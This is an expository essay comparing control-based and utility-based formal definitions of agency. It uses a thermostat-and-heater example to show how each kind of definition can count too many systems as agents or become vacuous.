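# Over-attribution of agency: thermostats under control accounts and arbitrary policies under utility accounts

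## Two ways to define an agent, and two ways a definition can admit too much

An agent, in the most general sense, is something that acts. Philosophy, biology, economics, control engineering and artificial intelligence all define the concept differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* distinguishes a very broad sense from a much narrower one. In the broad sense, agency is nearly everywhere, because any two things in a causal relationship act on each other. Philosophers usually use the narrower sense, in which agency is the performance of intentional actions. The standard theory explains those actions by the actor's beliefs, desires and intentions.

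Formal definitions tend to fall between these extremes. They identify agents by their effects on the world or by a pattern in their behavior, without referring to mental states. That makes them easy to apply to a bacterium, a firm or a computer program, since nobody has to settle first whether it has a mind. The risk is over-attribution, or calling too many things agents.

A standard puzzle is whether a thermostat acts when it keeps a room at 20 degrees, and whether a rock acts when it rolls down a hill. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) takes this pair from the philosopher Daniel Dennett and asks what principle could decide such cases. The thermostat may be little more than a metal strip that bends as it warms, and the rock, like the room, ends up in much the same state from many different starting points. This makes it hard to defend the intuition that the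 thermostat does something about the temperature while the rock merely falls.

Specialists disagree about the thermostat too. David Poole and Alan Mackworth's textbook section *Agents Situated in Environments* treats a heater's thermostat as an agent with built-in preferences that it arguably does not know it has. In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026) think most people would not call it a true agent, because it only reacts.

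### Control

Nearly all the formal definitions share a few terms. A system receives inputs and produces outputs, and its history is the record of both so far. Its policy is a rule that gives its next output for each possible history or, if the system behaves partly at random, the probability of each output. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, writes this as $\pi(a \mid h)$, the probability of action $a$ after history $h$. A policy also covers histories that never occur, so a thermostat in a room that never drops below 20 degrees still has a definite response to 15.

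A textbook chapter on Caltech's website defines feedback as a connection between two or more changing systems in which each influences the other. The temperature of a room moves the thermostat's switch, which changes the temperature by turning the heater on or off. This feedback is negative, meaning that the response opposes the deviation, so a drop in temperature brings heat. Engineers call it control when such feedback keeps a quantity near a chosen value, the set point, despite disturbances like an open window.

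"Control" can also mean, more broadly, the ability to make a difference. This sense is based on reachable states. Given a starting state and a fixed number of steps, a state is reachable if some sequence of the system's available actions would lead to it. The more states the system can reach, the more it can do to its surroundings.

Empowerment turns this into a number. It is the most information, in bits, that a system's available actions can carry about its later sensed state. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) traces the idea to work by Klyubin and colleagues in 2005 and gives the formula, which in slightly simplified notation is

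$$\text{empowerment} = \max_{p(a_1,\dots,a_n)} I(A_1,\dots,A_n;\,O_n).$$

$O_n$ is what the system senses right after its last action. $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits of information the actions provide about $O_n$. The maximum is over all probability distributions over the actions.

Salge and colleagues show in *Empowerment* (2013) that, in a world without chance, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the system can reach. With eight such states it is three bits, and with only one it is zero. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) gives a short proof. The action sequence fixes the final state, so knowing the sequence removes all uncertainty about that state. The information the sequence gives about the final state therefore equals the initial uncertainty about it, which cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of reachable states. Choosing one action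 sequence for each reachable state, and picking among those sequences with equal probability, attains that limit.

Nothing in the formula refers to a goal or to knowledge. Csaky (2026) proves in *Prediction and Empowerment* that a system can have any whole number of bits of empowerment while its record of actions and observations carries no information about the hidden facts of its world. In one of Csaky's examples, a robot can work a light switch but learns nothing about the latch it cannot see.

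On the control account, an agent is a system that steers, regulates or can influence which states of the world come about. These verbs are not equivalent, so it matters which one an author relies on. A parked crane, for example, can influence a great deal but regulates nothing. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) surveys definitions of agency and credits cybernetics, the mid-century study of control and communication in animals and machines, with the idea of behavior that adapts to achieve an objective. It also quotes Flint's description of an optimizing system as a part of the universe that moves predictably toward a small set of target configurations.

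Tsiokos (2026), in *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds*, defines agency by influence rather than objectives. A system must be stable enough to have a boundary and a set of feasible actions, and at least two policies open to it must lead to measurably different futures outside it, whether or not it prefers one of them.

### Utility

A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for higher-ranked outcomes. An outcome may be a final state or a whole course of events. When chance affects the outcome, the usual practice is to multiply each number by the outcome's probability and add up the results, which gives the expected utility.

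The utility account of agency is that an agent is a system whose behavior maximizes, or is well predicted by maximizing, a utility function. Levine writes the maximizing version as

$$\pi^* \in \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim Q_\pi}[u(\tau)],$$

where $\tau$ is a complete course of events, $u$ is the utility function, and $Q_\pi$ gives the probability of each course of events if the system follows policy $\pi$. Those probabilities come from the system's model of the world, which may be wrong. Levine's example is a delivery drone whose map mislabels a highway as the destination. It sets the pizza down in traffic, and relative to its map it has done well.

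Read strictly, "maximizes" would exclude almost everything, including people. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks (2025)* notes that real actors maximize only approximately and are still agents. The predictive wording allows for this. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) call a system goal-directed, with respect to a given utility function, to the extent that supposing it is optimizing that function predicts its behavior well. In their example, a mouse starts in the middle of a row, sees cheese to its left or right, and moves toward the cheese 80 percent of the time. The mouse is not maximizing its chance of cheese, but someone who assumes it is trying to get the cheese, and allows for some error, will predict its moves better than someone who assumes it moves at random.

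Many definitions borrow from both families. Abel and colleagues begin from the idea that agency is a capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal, which adds a "target" to a control account. A target here means whatever a system is supposedly steering toward, whether that is a set of states, a variable to hold steady or a utility function.

### Over-inclusion and vacuity

Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, encountered two kinds of over-attribution while reviewing existing definitions to separate software agents from ordinary programs. One definition, from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence, says that an agent is anything one can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. If the environment is whatever supplies the input and receives the output, then taking input counts as sensing,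 giving output counts as acting, and every program is an agent, including a payroll program.

Franklin and Graesser proposed a stricter definition, in which an autonomous agent is part of an environment, senses it, and acts on it over time, in pursuit of its own agenda and in a way that affects what it senses later. The payroll program no longer qualifies, because its output does not normally change its later input and because it runs once, then stops until somebody calls it again. Franklin and Graesser accepted that a thermostat meets every requirement, though they conceded that the class they had defined was too large to be useful without further conditions.

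The stricter definition is over-inclusive. It rules out some systems but still admits others that seem too simple to be agents. The textbook definition, read loosely, is vacuous, at least when applied to programs. No possible behavior could fail it, so passing it gives no information. Critics of control accounts mostly object to over-inclusion, while critics of utility accounts mostly object to vacuity, on the grounds that every policy maximizes some utility function.

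Over-inclusion and vacuity require different evidence. To show that a definition is over-inclusive, a critic needs an example that satisfies it and a judgment that the example is not an agent. A commenter on the LessWrong post *decomposing agency capabilities without desires* has a rule of thumb of this sort, checking whether a proposed definition would make a black hole an agent. A defender can always dispute the judgment, as Franklin and Graesser in effect did with the thermostat. To show that a definition is vacuous, a critic needs only a proof that everything satisfies it, and a defender can't answer that proof by accepting one more odd agent.

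How much it matters that a definition is over-inclusive or vacuous depends on what the definition is for. Russell and Norvig, in a passage that Franklin and Graesser quote, describe the notion of an agent as a tool for analyzing systems, not a way to divide the world into agents and non-agents. Counting a thermostat as an agent is harmless for someone who only wants a convenient way to describe a heating system. The faults matter more when the definition has to separate agents from other systems, because an over-inclusive definition admits some of the wrong systems and a vacuous one cannot separate them at all. Kagan and colleagues worry that people who label systems as agents based on outward performance alone will go on to credit them with responsibility or moral standing that they do not have.

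A definition that admits too much also makes predictions worse. In *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance*, Hallgren (2026) treats calling something an agent as a choice of model, judged by the predictions it supports. One case is a slime mold, a single-celled organism that finds the shortest path through a maze to food. Control theorists consider it a minimal agent because they require only set points and negative feedback. Their model predicts that it will quickly converge on good paths but won't learn from one trial to the next. Hallgren says cognitive scientists would probably deny that it is an agent, because it has no working memory and no mental representation of a goal.

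By this standard, an over-inclusive definition is still useful. If "agent" covers every negative feedback device, someone told that the box on the wall is an agent can expect the room to warm up again after a window is shut. They can't expect the box to plan or learn, though a reader used to human and animal agents may well do so. A vacuous definition supports no expectations. Since the label was certain to apply, applying it rules out no behavior and provides zero bits of information.

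Sometimes a system is wrongly counted as an agent because it was described incorrectly, not because the definition is too broad. Tsiokos constructs a case in which an outside schedule drives the changes. An observer who mistakes the schedule for the system's own choice of action calculates one bit of empowerment, but the correct model gives zero, which removes the spurious agent. A better model would not exclude the thermostat from Franklin and Graesser's class of agents, because it meets their conditions even when correctly described.

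### The heater example

A very small model, with a room, a switch and one time step, is enough to compare the definitions on identical behavior. The room starts cold or comfortable, with equal chance. The switch then goes to "on" or "off". "On" raises the temperature by one level, from cold to comfortable or from comfortable to hot. "Off" leaves the temperature unchanged.

Whatever operates the switch can detect whether the room starts out cold or comfortable. A deterministic policy therefore specifies one output for each state, and there are four such policies.

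| Policy | Output if the room is cold | Output if the room is comfortable |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | on | off |
| Always on | on | on |
| Always off | off | off |
| Reversed | off | on |

Policies that involve chance fit the same scheme. Each is a pair of probabilities of switching on, the first for a cold room and the second for a comfortable one. A policy of tossing a coin in both cases is (½, ½), and the thermostat is (1, 0).

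The setup closely resembles MacDermott and colleagues' mouse, which also faces two equally likely situations and has two possible moves. Because the model stops after one step, it leaves out one feature of a real thermostat, the return of the changed temperature to the sensor. "Cold", "comfortable" and "hot" are only names for three temperatures, so any ranking of them has to come from a utility function that somebody adds. The model also doesn't specify what operates the switch, so the table would be the same whether a metal strip, a microchip or a person following written instructions carried out the thermostat policy.

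## How control definitions come to count thermostats, rivers and feedback loops

The main definitions of control are based on negative feedback, a tendency to end up in the same few states, or the ability to affect what happens next. A thermostat meets all of them, while rivers and rolling balls meet only some. Most of these definitions were meant to describe purpose, optimization, or a quantity for a robot to maximize, rather than agency, so over-inclusion becomes a problem when someone uses them to decide what is an agent.

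### Negative feedback

The cybernetic definition comes from *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943). Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics* traces it to wartime work on an anti-aircraft predictor, which was supposed to forecast where a plane would be by the time a shell arrived. The predictor was not a success, but it led Wiener to think of purpose in terms of negative feedback.

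The 1943 paper considers only an object's inputs and outputs, not its internal structure. It defines "behavior" as any change in an object relative to its surroundings. Since that covers nearly everything, the paper narrows the category in stages. Behavior is active if the object itself supplies the energy for its output. A thrown stone is passive because its energy comes directly from the throw. Active behavior is purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object has a definite relation to another object or event. Purposeful behavior is "teleological" if negative feedback guides it, so that the object's remaining distance from the goal affects what it does next.

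A torpedo that homes in on its target meets these conditions, but many things do not. A clock runs in an orderly way but toward no final condition. A gun may serve somebody's purpose, but it can equally well fire at random. An amplifier that returns some of its output to its input has positive feedback, which adds to the signal instead of correcting it.

Rosenblueth and colleagues never mention a thermostat, although the philosopher R. B. Perry had used one as an example in 1917 when discussing a nearly identical view. A thermostat fits their description as well as the torpedo does, since it too works by negative feedback. They could still rank it below a cat. A cat predicts where a mouse will be and runs there, whereas an amoeba only follows what it is reacting to, and a simple thermostat likewise makes no predictions. But systems that don't predict still count as teleological, so the thermostat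 does too. Rosenblueth and colleagues would not have minded this, because they wanted one analysis for machines and organisms.

In the heater example, only the thermostat policy passes, out of four. "Always on" and "always off" do not respond to the temperature. The reversed policy does respond, but it heats a comfortable room and leaves a cold one cold, so it never corrects an uncomfortable temperature.

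Whether an object meets the requirement to supply its own energy depends on how the object is described. The room's warmth bends a thermostat's metal strip, so the strip alone is passive, but the strip together with the furnace and its fuel is active. *The Teleological Mechanism* makes the same point about a plant, which is passive if one thinks of the sunlight it lives on and active if one thinks of the energy it has stored.

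A good deal depends on this requirement, because negative feedback by itself is easy to find in inanimate nature. Suppose a heater's output is proportional to the gap $e$ between the temperature and the set point, so that in each minute it removes a fixed fraction $k$ of the gap:

$$e_{t+1} = (1-k)\,e_t, \qquad 0<k<1.$$

With $k = \tfrac12$, a gap of 8 degrees shrinks to 4, then 2, then 1. A ball creeping through syrup toward the bottom of a bowl obeys nearly the same equation, with $e$ as its distance from the bottom, because the slope pushes it back harder the farther out it is. The equation Hallgren gives for control theorists' model of the slime mold also contains a term of this form. Rosenblueth and colleagues can exclude the ball because its energy came from whoever lifted it to the rim.

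Two lakes joined by a channel are harder to exclude. Water runs from the higher lake to the lower until the levels match, and the flow weakens as the difference shrinks. If both lakes are part of the system, the system supplies its own energy. Only the requirement that "signals" come back from the goal could then exclude it, and the paper does not define a signal.

The philosopher Richard Taylor criticized the whole scheme in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (Taylor, 1950). He observes that a static object exhibits "behavior" if the things around it are moving. This is true but a weak objection, since the 1943 paper had already called its notion of behavior too broad to be useful without further conditions. A more serious objection is that it is difficult to specify an inanimate process's goal without tacitly bringing in human purposes.

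In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener replied that Taylor seemed to object to almost everything they had written. They asked readers to imagine a car chasing a man down a road to run him over. They then asked whether the analysis of the car's behavior would change in any important way if mechanical sensors and controls guided it instead of a driver.

The car is a good answer to the claim that machines cannot have purposes, but it does not prevent over-inclusion, because the same reasoning also gives the thermostat a purpose. It also leaves open what determines the goal. If the goal is whatever value the corrections stop at, then the thermostat's goal is 20 degrees, with no reference to what people want, but the ball's goal is the bottom of the bowl. If the goal is what the device is for, the ball is excluded, but the definition then relies on the human purposes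 that Taylor complained of. Taylor preferred to explain purpose through belief and desire, which are inside the system.

### Convergence on a few states

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an optimizing system without separating a controller from the thing it controls. Such a system tends to evolve toward a set of target configurations from any starting point in a larger set, the basin of attraction, and continues to do so despite perturbations. For example, builders, their materials and the site together form one optimizing system. If somebody removes a wall overnight, the builders put it back and still finish the house.

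A ball in a valley satisfies the definition, as Flint accepts. The basin is the set of places in the valley where the ball could start, the target is the bottom, and a push along the way makes no difference to where the ball ends up. A ball in a bowl satisfies it for the same reasons, provided there is friction, because otherwise the ball would roll back and forth forever.

Flint's definition also covers rivers, though the essay does not discuss them. In a valley that drains into a lake, a fixed amount of water runs down to the lake wherever it starts, and if somebody carries a bucketful back uphill, that runs down too. The target set, "all the water in the lake", is also much smaller than the basin. If the lake covers a tenth of the valley, one drop placed at random has a one in ten chance of landing in it, but ten drops have only a one in ten billion chance of all landing in it. Evaporation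 will eventually remove the water from the lake, but Flint allows the definition to apply over a limited period.

The river does not count as an optimizing system if the target is its present course, because it may well stay in the new channel after a landslide diverts it. Similarly, a satellite that is nudged stays in its new orbit. Flint says the satellite is not an optimizing system for this reason, but later gives a satellite in orbit as an example of a system looping through target states.

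Billiard balls seem to meet the definition as worded, though Flint excludes them too. Moving one ball while they are all in motion changes the arrangement in which they come to rest, and Flint concludes that no target set survives the disturbance. But "all the balls at rest" is a target set, a tiny part of all the combinations of position and speed, and the balls reach it whether or not anyone interferes. It contains many arrangements, as does the target set for a tree, which Flint counts as an optimizing system even though cutting off a branch changes its final shape. Excluding billiard balls therefore requires a further rule that "at rest" is not the kind of target that counts.

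In the heater example, only the thermostat policy brings the room to the same final temperature from both starting temperatures. But if the model runs for many steps and "hot" is as warm as the room can get, a heater that is always on makes the room hot from every starting point, and does so again if somebody cools the room. It meets the control definition, with "hot" as its target, though it has no sensor and no feedback.

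A review printed below the essay points out that the words "despite perturbations" add nothing. A perturbation that leaves the system inside the basin of attraction only moves it to another starting point from which it would have reached the target anyway. Without those words, the definition describes a standard attractor in dynamical systems, and attractors are very common.

Flint's essay treats optimizing systems as a larger class than goal-directed agents, and counts a tree only as an optimizing system. The reviewer complains that the essay never explains the difference, and suggests that an agent must also learn, so that it can succeed without knowing in advance what sort of world it is in. The reviewer says that a definition without learning would put bacteria and runaway global warming in the same category as a dangerous AI.

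The essay offers ways to compare optimizing systems. One is robustness, the range of disturbances a system can absorb. A barrier on the slope stops the ball, but a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom can lift it over. Another is retargetability, which is high when a microscopic change would give the system a different target. Altering a few of the robot's memory cells could make it move the ball to the top of the hill, but no microscopic change to the ball alone would send it there. Turning a thermostat's dial is not a microscopic change, but it is a small one that gives the system a new target. Retargetability therefore separates the thermostat from the ball and the river, but Flint uses it to compare optimizing systems, not as a condition for being one.

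### Bottle caps and livers

*Defining optimization* notes that there is no accepted formal definition of an optimizing system, and that people tend to think they know one when they see it. Counterexamples are therefore important for judging proposed definitions. The best known, in Filan's *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, is directed at the view that a system optimizes a quantity to the extent that the quantity is much higher than it would be if the system did not exist or did something random.

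Without its cap, a bottle would lose much of its water to evaporation or spills, so by the removal test the cap is optimizing for water in the bottle. Filan thinks the cap is just a rigid object that some optimizer designed, but admits that the example is not very compelling. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose definition of optimization is one of those Filan criticizes, could reply that a cap is easier to describe as a rigid object than as an optimizer.

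Filan's liver is a better counterexample because it is difficult to describe in any terms. If the liver stopped working, Filan would die and earn nothing, and it is hard to think of anything else the liver could do that would raise Filan's bank balance much. By the removal test, the liver is optimizing the bank balance. Filan thinks it makes more sense to say that the liver removes toxins and makes proteins, and concludes that a better definition should look at the processes inside a system.

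The test can also miss real optimizers. In a later post, *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan imagines playing Go well while a master, Shin Jinseo, waits out of sight, ready to take over if Filan plays badly or vanishes. Removing Filan would then improve the result, even though Filan is plainly trying to win.

Flint's definition rightly excludes the cap. The cap holds water that is already inside, but nothing brings back a molecule that gets out, so the target set is no smaller than the basin. Flint rejects the question of whether the liver is an optimizer. The person and the surrounding economy together make up an optimizing system, and asking whether the liver is the part that does the optimizing is like asking whether a planet or its star is doing the orbiting. This makes the definition less useful for defining agency, because agents are usually parts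 of the world and Flint's definition applies to whole systems.

### Influence over what happens next

Empowerment, by contrast, starts with a part that can act and surroundings it can affect. *Empowerment* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) defines it as the information capacity of an agent's "actuation channel", whose inputs are actions and whose output is what the system later senses. This capacity is the maximum in the formula given earlier. The measure was meant to replace utility functions that designers had to adjust case by case, so the paper assumes there is an agent.

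The heater example shows what happens when empowerment becomes a test. Start with a cold room. "On" leads to comfortable and "off" leaves it cold, so the final temperature reveals the position of the switch. If the switch goes on with probability $p$, the information its position gives about the final temperature is

$$I = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

This is greatest at $p = \tfrac12$, where it equals 1 bit. A room that starts comfortable gives the same answer, with "comfortable" and "hot" as the two outcomes. The thermostat never uses $p=\tfrac12$. In a cold room it always switches on, which makes $p=1$ and $I=0$. But empowerment is the maximum over all values of $p$, so the system's actual policy doesn't affect it. Empowerment is 1 bit under all four policies. If the switch jams and only one action is left, empowerment is 0.

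The calculation assumes a sensor that distinguishes all three temperatures. A strip that registers only "cold" or "not cold" would give the same reading for comfortable and hot, so a thermostat using it would have no empowerment in a comfortable room. With the better sensor and two steps, starting from cold, there are four possible action sequences but only three final temperatures, because "on, off" and "off, on" both end at comfortable. The empowerment is therefore $\log_2 3$, or about 1.58 bits.

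A ball or a river has no set of actions to choose from. To guard against false positives, Tsiokos includes two "null regimes", simple cases in which a sound measure of agency should be zero. One is a system that changes over time but has only one action available. Its empowerment is 0 over one, two and three steps because it cannot steer those changes. In the other, an observer mistakes an outside schedule for the system's own choice.

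Both apply to the river. On an ordinary description it has one action, which is to run downhill. The correct figure is again 0 even if "high" and "low" are treated as two actions because the river moves boulders in flood and only sand in a dry month. Rain determines the level, so this is a case of the outside schedule.

The null regimes do not exclude the thermostat. Tsiokos adds further requirements, but they concern persistence. The system must have states in which it can keep itself safe with actions it has the resources to take, and it must hold together as a stable object. In a simulation where actions used up resources and the system could not repair itself, no such states remained. A thermostat that wears out slowly and uses no resources to flip its switch meets both requirements.

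Tsiokos offers a way to rank systems above a thermostat. In each of two simulated worlds, the system had about 1.05 bits of empowerment over one step. Over two steps, it had 1.66 bits in the world where the order of its moves mattered and 1.12 bits in the world where order had little effect. Tsiokos presents this as the simplest way an agent can be more than a thermostat.

*Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments* (Kapelko, 2026) gives a stricter definition, under which an agent tries to increase its empowerment and balances this against curiosity, a drive toward situations that its model of the world predicts badly. A thermostat doesn't meet this definition because it has one bit of empowerment and does nothing to increase it.

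Empowerment also depends on which actions count as "available". Tsiokos insists that an action must be something the system can really control, which excludes the outside schedule. But the temperature determines what a thermostat does, just as rain determines the level of a river. If an action is available only when the system might actually take it in the circumstances, the thermostat has one action in each state and no empowerment. The same is true of anything else that follows a fixed rule, however clever. To avoid that result, one has to count the actions that the mechanism could carry out under a different policy. The thermostat then has one bit of empowerment again, and the river stays at zero only because nobody thinks of the water level as a control that the river operates.

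### When regulation leaves no trace

A different problem arises when a thermostat works perfectly. If an observer records the switch position and the final temperature on many days, the record does not show the thermostat's influence. The table compares the information in that record with the empowerment of each policy.

| Policy | Chance the room ends comfortable | Information the switch gives about the final temperature | Empowerment |
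|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | 1 | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Always on | ½ | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Always off | ½ | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Coin toss | ½ | ½ bit | 1 bit |
| Reversed | 0 | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Under the thermostat policy the room always ends up at the same comfortable temperature, so the final temperature isn't correlated with the switch. The reversed policy never produces a comfortable room, but the correlation is perfect because "on" always goes with hot and "off" with cold. An observer who used these correlations to detect control would pick the reversed policy, which is the worst regulator of the five, and miss the thermostat policy, which is the best.

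Noting the starting temperature as well doesn't help, because the thermostat always does the same thing in the same circumstances and so gives the observer nothing to compare. The way to find its influence is to override it. If someone holds the switch off in a cold room, the room stays cold. (Whether the thermostat would change its own policy if somebody rewired the heater is a separate matter.)

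In *Restoring Purpose in Behavior*, Yin argues that one-way causation, in which an input produces an output with no feedback to the input, does not fit any control system with negative feedback. On this view, organisms are collections of such systems and control their own perceptual input. In the heater example, an experimenter who measured only the response to input would find a perfect relation between a cold room and the switch being on. That relation describes the thermostat's policy but not what the policy achieves.

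### Which part is in control

*Inside every white box there are two black boxes trying to get out* (Glanville, 1982) concludes that a room also controls its thermostat. People say that the thermostat controls the heating, but the room's temperature makes the thermostat switch, and that temperature is partly a product of the heating. So "the heating system at least partially controls the thermostat". For Glanville, which part of a feedback loop is the controller depends on one's point of view.

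Under the thermostat policy, the starting temperature determines the switch's position, so the room sends 1 bit to the switch, which is also the most the switch can send to the room. Anyone who treats the room's temperature as its action must give the room the same score.

The thermostat has a set point and the room does not, but this difference alone does not show which quantity is being controlled. Turning the dial from 20 to 22 makes the room warmer, and opening a window makes the heater run longer, so if the dial sets the temperature, the weather sets the running time. Calling the temperature the controlled quantity and the running time only a means requires a reason to care about temperature. The people in the room have such a reason, which brings back Taylor's complaint about human purposes.

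Glanville's point causes the most difficulty for definitions based on influence, because applying them requires specifying whose actions count. It does not affect Flint's definition, which treats the heater, the thermostat and the room as one system and doesn't require identifying which of them is in control.

### Which systems pass

| System | Negative feedback | Convergence | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
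| Thermostat with its heater | Passes | Passes | Passes, with 1 bit |
| Heater always on, with a working switch | Fails | Passes over many steps | Passes, with 1 bit |
| Ball in a bowl | Fails, because its energy comes from outside | Passes | Fails, with one action |
| River running to a lake | Fails, unless a water level can be a signal | Passes | Fails, with one action |
| Moving billiard balls | Fails | Fails for Flint, but passes if the target is "at rest" | Fails, with one action |
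| Bottle cap | Fails | Fails | Fails, with one action |

The objection that rivers would count as agents applies mainly to convergence definitions, and requiring retargetability would largely answer it. Influence definitions measure what a system could do, so a heater that nobody ever turns off oddly scores as high as a working thermostat. Feedback definitions are the strictest about what a system actually does, but they still include the thermostat, for the same reason they include the torpedo. Excluding the thermostat would require a further condition, such as prediction or learning, that is unrelated to how well a system controls its surroundings.

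## How any behavior comes to maximize some utility function

Every control definition excludes something, even if only a bottle cap, but critics say that utility accounts exclude nothing. There are two simple ways to find a utility function that a given behavior maximizes. One is to use a constant function, and the other is to construct a function that fits the behavior.

### Constant and indicator utilities

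Suppose a utility function gives the same number, $c$, to every course of events. The expected utility is then $c$ under every policy:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim Q_\pi}[u(\tau)] = \sum_\tau Q_\pi(\tau)\,c = c.$$

If the reward is constant, every policy earns the same amount, so every policy maximizes it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell noted this in a 2000 paper on inverse reinforcement learning, the problem of inferring a system's goals from its behavior. A constant reward is always one of the solutions to that problem, whatever the system does.

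A utility function on which all possible policies tie doesn't distinguish any of them, so a defender of the utility account might require a system to do strictly better than the alternatives. An indicator utility, such as the one Daniel Dewey used in his 2011 paper "Learning What to Value", meets this requirement. For a deterministic policy $\pi$, it assigns 1 to a complete history if every output matches the one $\pi$ would have given at that point, and 0 otherwise. The policy $\pi$ is then certain to score 1, while any other policy's expected score is its probability of matching $\pi$ throughout.

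In the heater example, the indicator utility for the reversed policy is worth 1 if the room is cold and the switch goes to "off", or if the room is comfortable and the switch goes to "on". A policy that switches on with probability $p$ in a cold room and $q$ in a comfortable one has an expected utility of

$$\tfrac12(1-p)+\tfrac12 q.$$

The reversed policy, with $p=0$ and $q=1$, scores 1. The thermostat scores 0, and "always on", "always off" and the coin toss each score ½. The reversed policy is therefore the only one that maximizes this function, even though it is the worst regulator.

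The maximizing policy is unique only if every history of inputs can occur. If the room never started cold, the thermostat and "always off" would behave identically in every case that arose, so no utility function could rank one above the other.

A better-known version, from Shah's 2018 *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, awards one point for every step at which the system does what its policy prescribes. This gives the same answer as the all-or-nothing version if the number of steps is fixed. But if one wrong move could keep the system running for ten extra steps, it might lose one point and then gain ten by following the policy, so the all-or-nothing version is safer.

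Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, use a similar construction to argue that a suitable reward exists for training AI systems to do what their users intend. They gather every history of acceptable behavior into one set and reason that, unless the set is empty, there is a reward whose optimal policies stay within it. This existence proof is sound, but it doesn't help anyone find the reward, because writing out the set requires already knowing which behavior is acceptable.

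Every behavior maximizes a constant utility, so it can't predict which one will occur. An indicator utility predicts the behavior perfectly, but only because it contains a copy of that behavior. Picking out one of the heater's four deterministic policies takes two bits, and the same two bits pick out the matching indicator utility. An observer therefore has to know the policy before writing down the utility, and learns nothing more from doing so. So the predictive wording of the utility account doesn't prevent over-attribution by itself, because if any utility function is allowed, one will always predict everything a deterministic system does.

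*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to Shah, extends the idea to objects in general, even a rock rolling down a hill. Each object maximizes a utility function that assigns a value of 1 to the effects the object actually has.

### Deterministic policies and unique goals

The most general formal result comes from McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*. They consider only a system's outward behavior and assume that an observer knows its whole policy. The observer attributes to the system a goal and a belief that it is in a certain environment, which may be nothing like the real one. The goal is an event called success, which the system cannot sense. A policy is optimal for a given environment and goal if no other policy has a greater chance of achieving success at least once.

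Every policy, random or not, is optimal for some pairing of environment and goal. One example is any pairing whose environment never allows success, which McGregor and colleagues call "doom". Every policy has zero chance of success there, so all policies are equally good, as they are under a constant utility function.

A companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), also proves that a policy is *uniquely* optimal for some pairing exactly when it is deterministic. The proof has two halves.

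One half of the argument shows that a random policy never does strictly better than every other policy. Any random policy is a mixture of other policies, meaning that a system could produce the same behavior by drawing one of them at the start and sticking to it. The coin toss in the heater example, for instance, is an even mixture of "always on" and "always off". A mixture's chance of success is the average of its components' chances, so at least one component does as well as the mixture or better. To find the components in the general case, McGregor and colleagues look for a history after which the policy's output is random, split the probabilities at that point in two different ways, and leave the rest of the policy unchanged.

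The other half constructs, for any deterministic policy $\pi$, an environment in which only $\pi$ is sure to succeed. As long as the system's outputs match those of $\pi$, the environment sends it a uniformly random input at each step, and there is a ¾ chance of success. After the first mismatch, the environment permanently turns into doom.

The policy $\pi$ fails $n$ times in a row with probability $(1/4)^n$, which shrinks toward zero as $n$ grows, so it is certain to succeed eventually. A policy that is bound to depart from $\pi$ at the first step gets only one chance to succeed, with probability ¾. If it is bound to depart at the third step, it gets three chances and succeeds with probability $1-(1/4)^3$, or about 98 percent. Any departure, however late or unlikely, leaves some chance that the policy is doomed before it succeeds, so no other policy is certain to succeed.

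Both kinds of randomness are necessary. If success were guaranteed at some step, the system's later actions would make no difference, and many policies would tie. If some input could never arrive, policies that differed only in their response to it would also tie. A room that never starts cold has this second problem, which McGregor and colleagues avoid by letting the observer choose the environment. The thermostat can then be uniquely optimal even in a room that is always comfortable, if it "believes" the room might be cold.

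The result holds when all policies are in the competition. It can fail when the system has limited memory, as the puzzle of the absent-minded driver shows. In McGregor and colleagues' version, a driver on a road with endless identical exits wants to take the second one but can't remember having passed any. Someone who continues with probability $p$ at each exit succeeds with probability $p(1-p)$, which is greatest at $p=\tfrac12$. The best policy available to this driver is therefore random, and it is uniquely the best. The mixing argument doesn't apply, because a driver who drew "always continue" or "always exit" at the start would have to remember which it was. (It would also do no good, since neither ever reaches the second exit and takes it.)

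According to a theorem by McGregor and colleagues, determinism is the only distinctive feature of the behavior of systems that are optimal for some goal. They call this result "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'". They concede that it isn't surprising as mathematics, but they think it challenges anyone who hopes to detect agents from behavior alone.

Random policies fail the requirement of unique optimality, so it is not vacuous, but it sorts systems badly. It excludes MacDermott and colleagues' mouse, which goes toward the cheese 80 percent of the time, but admits a heater that is always off. A philosopher who cares about agency would surely want to admit the mouse and exclude the heater.

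The theorem also gives no way to rank the attributions that fit. Dennett, whose work inspired the project, held that treating a system as having beliefs and goals is much more useful for some systems than for others. McGregor and colleagues consider this distinction a crucial missing component of their framework. One can always attribute to a system the belief that it will fail unless it acts exactly as it does, but they suspect that this would rarely, if ever, usefully explain what a real agent does. They think limits on memory and other resources may help draw the distinction, but they have only begun to study them.

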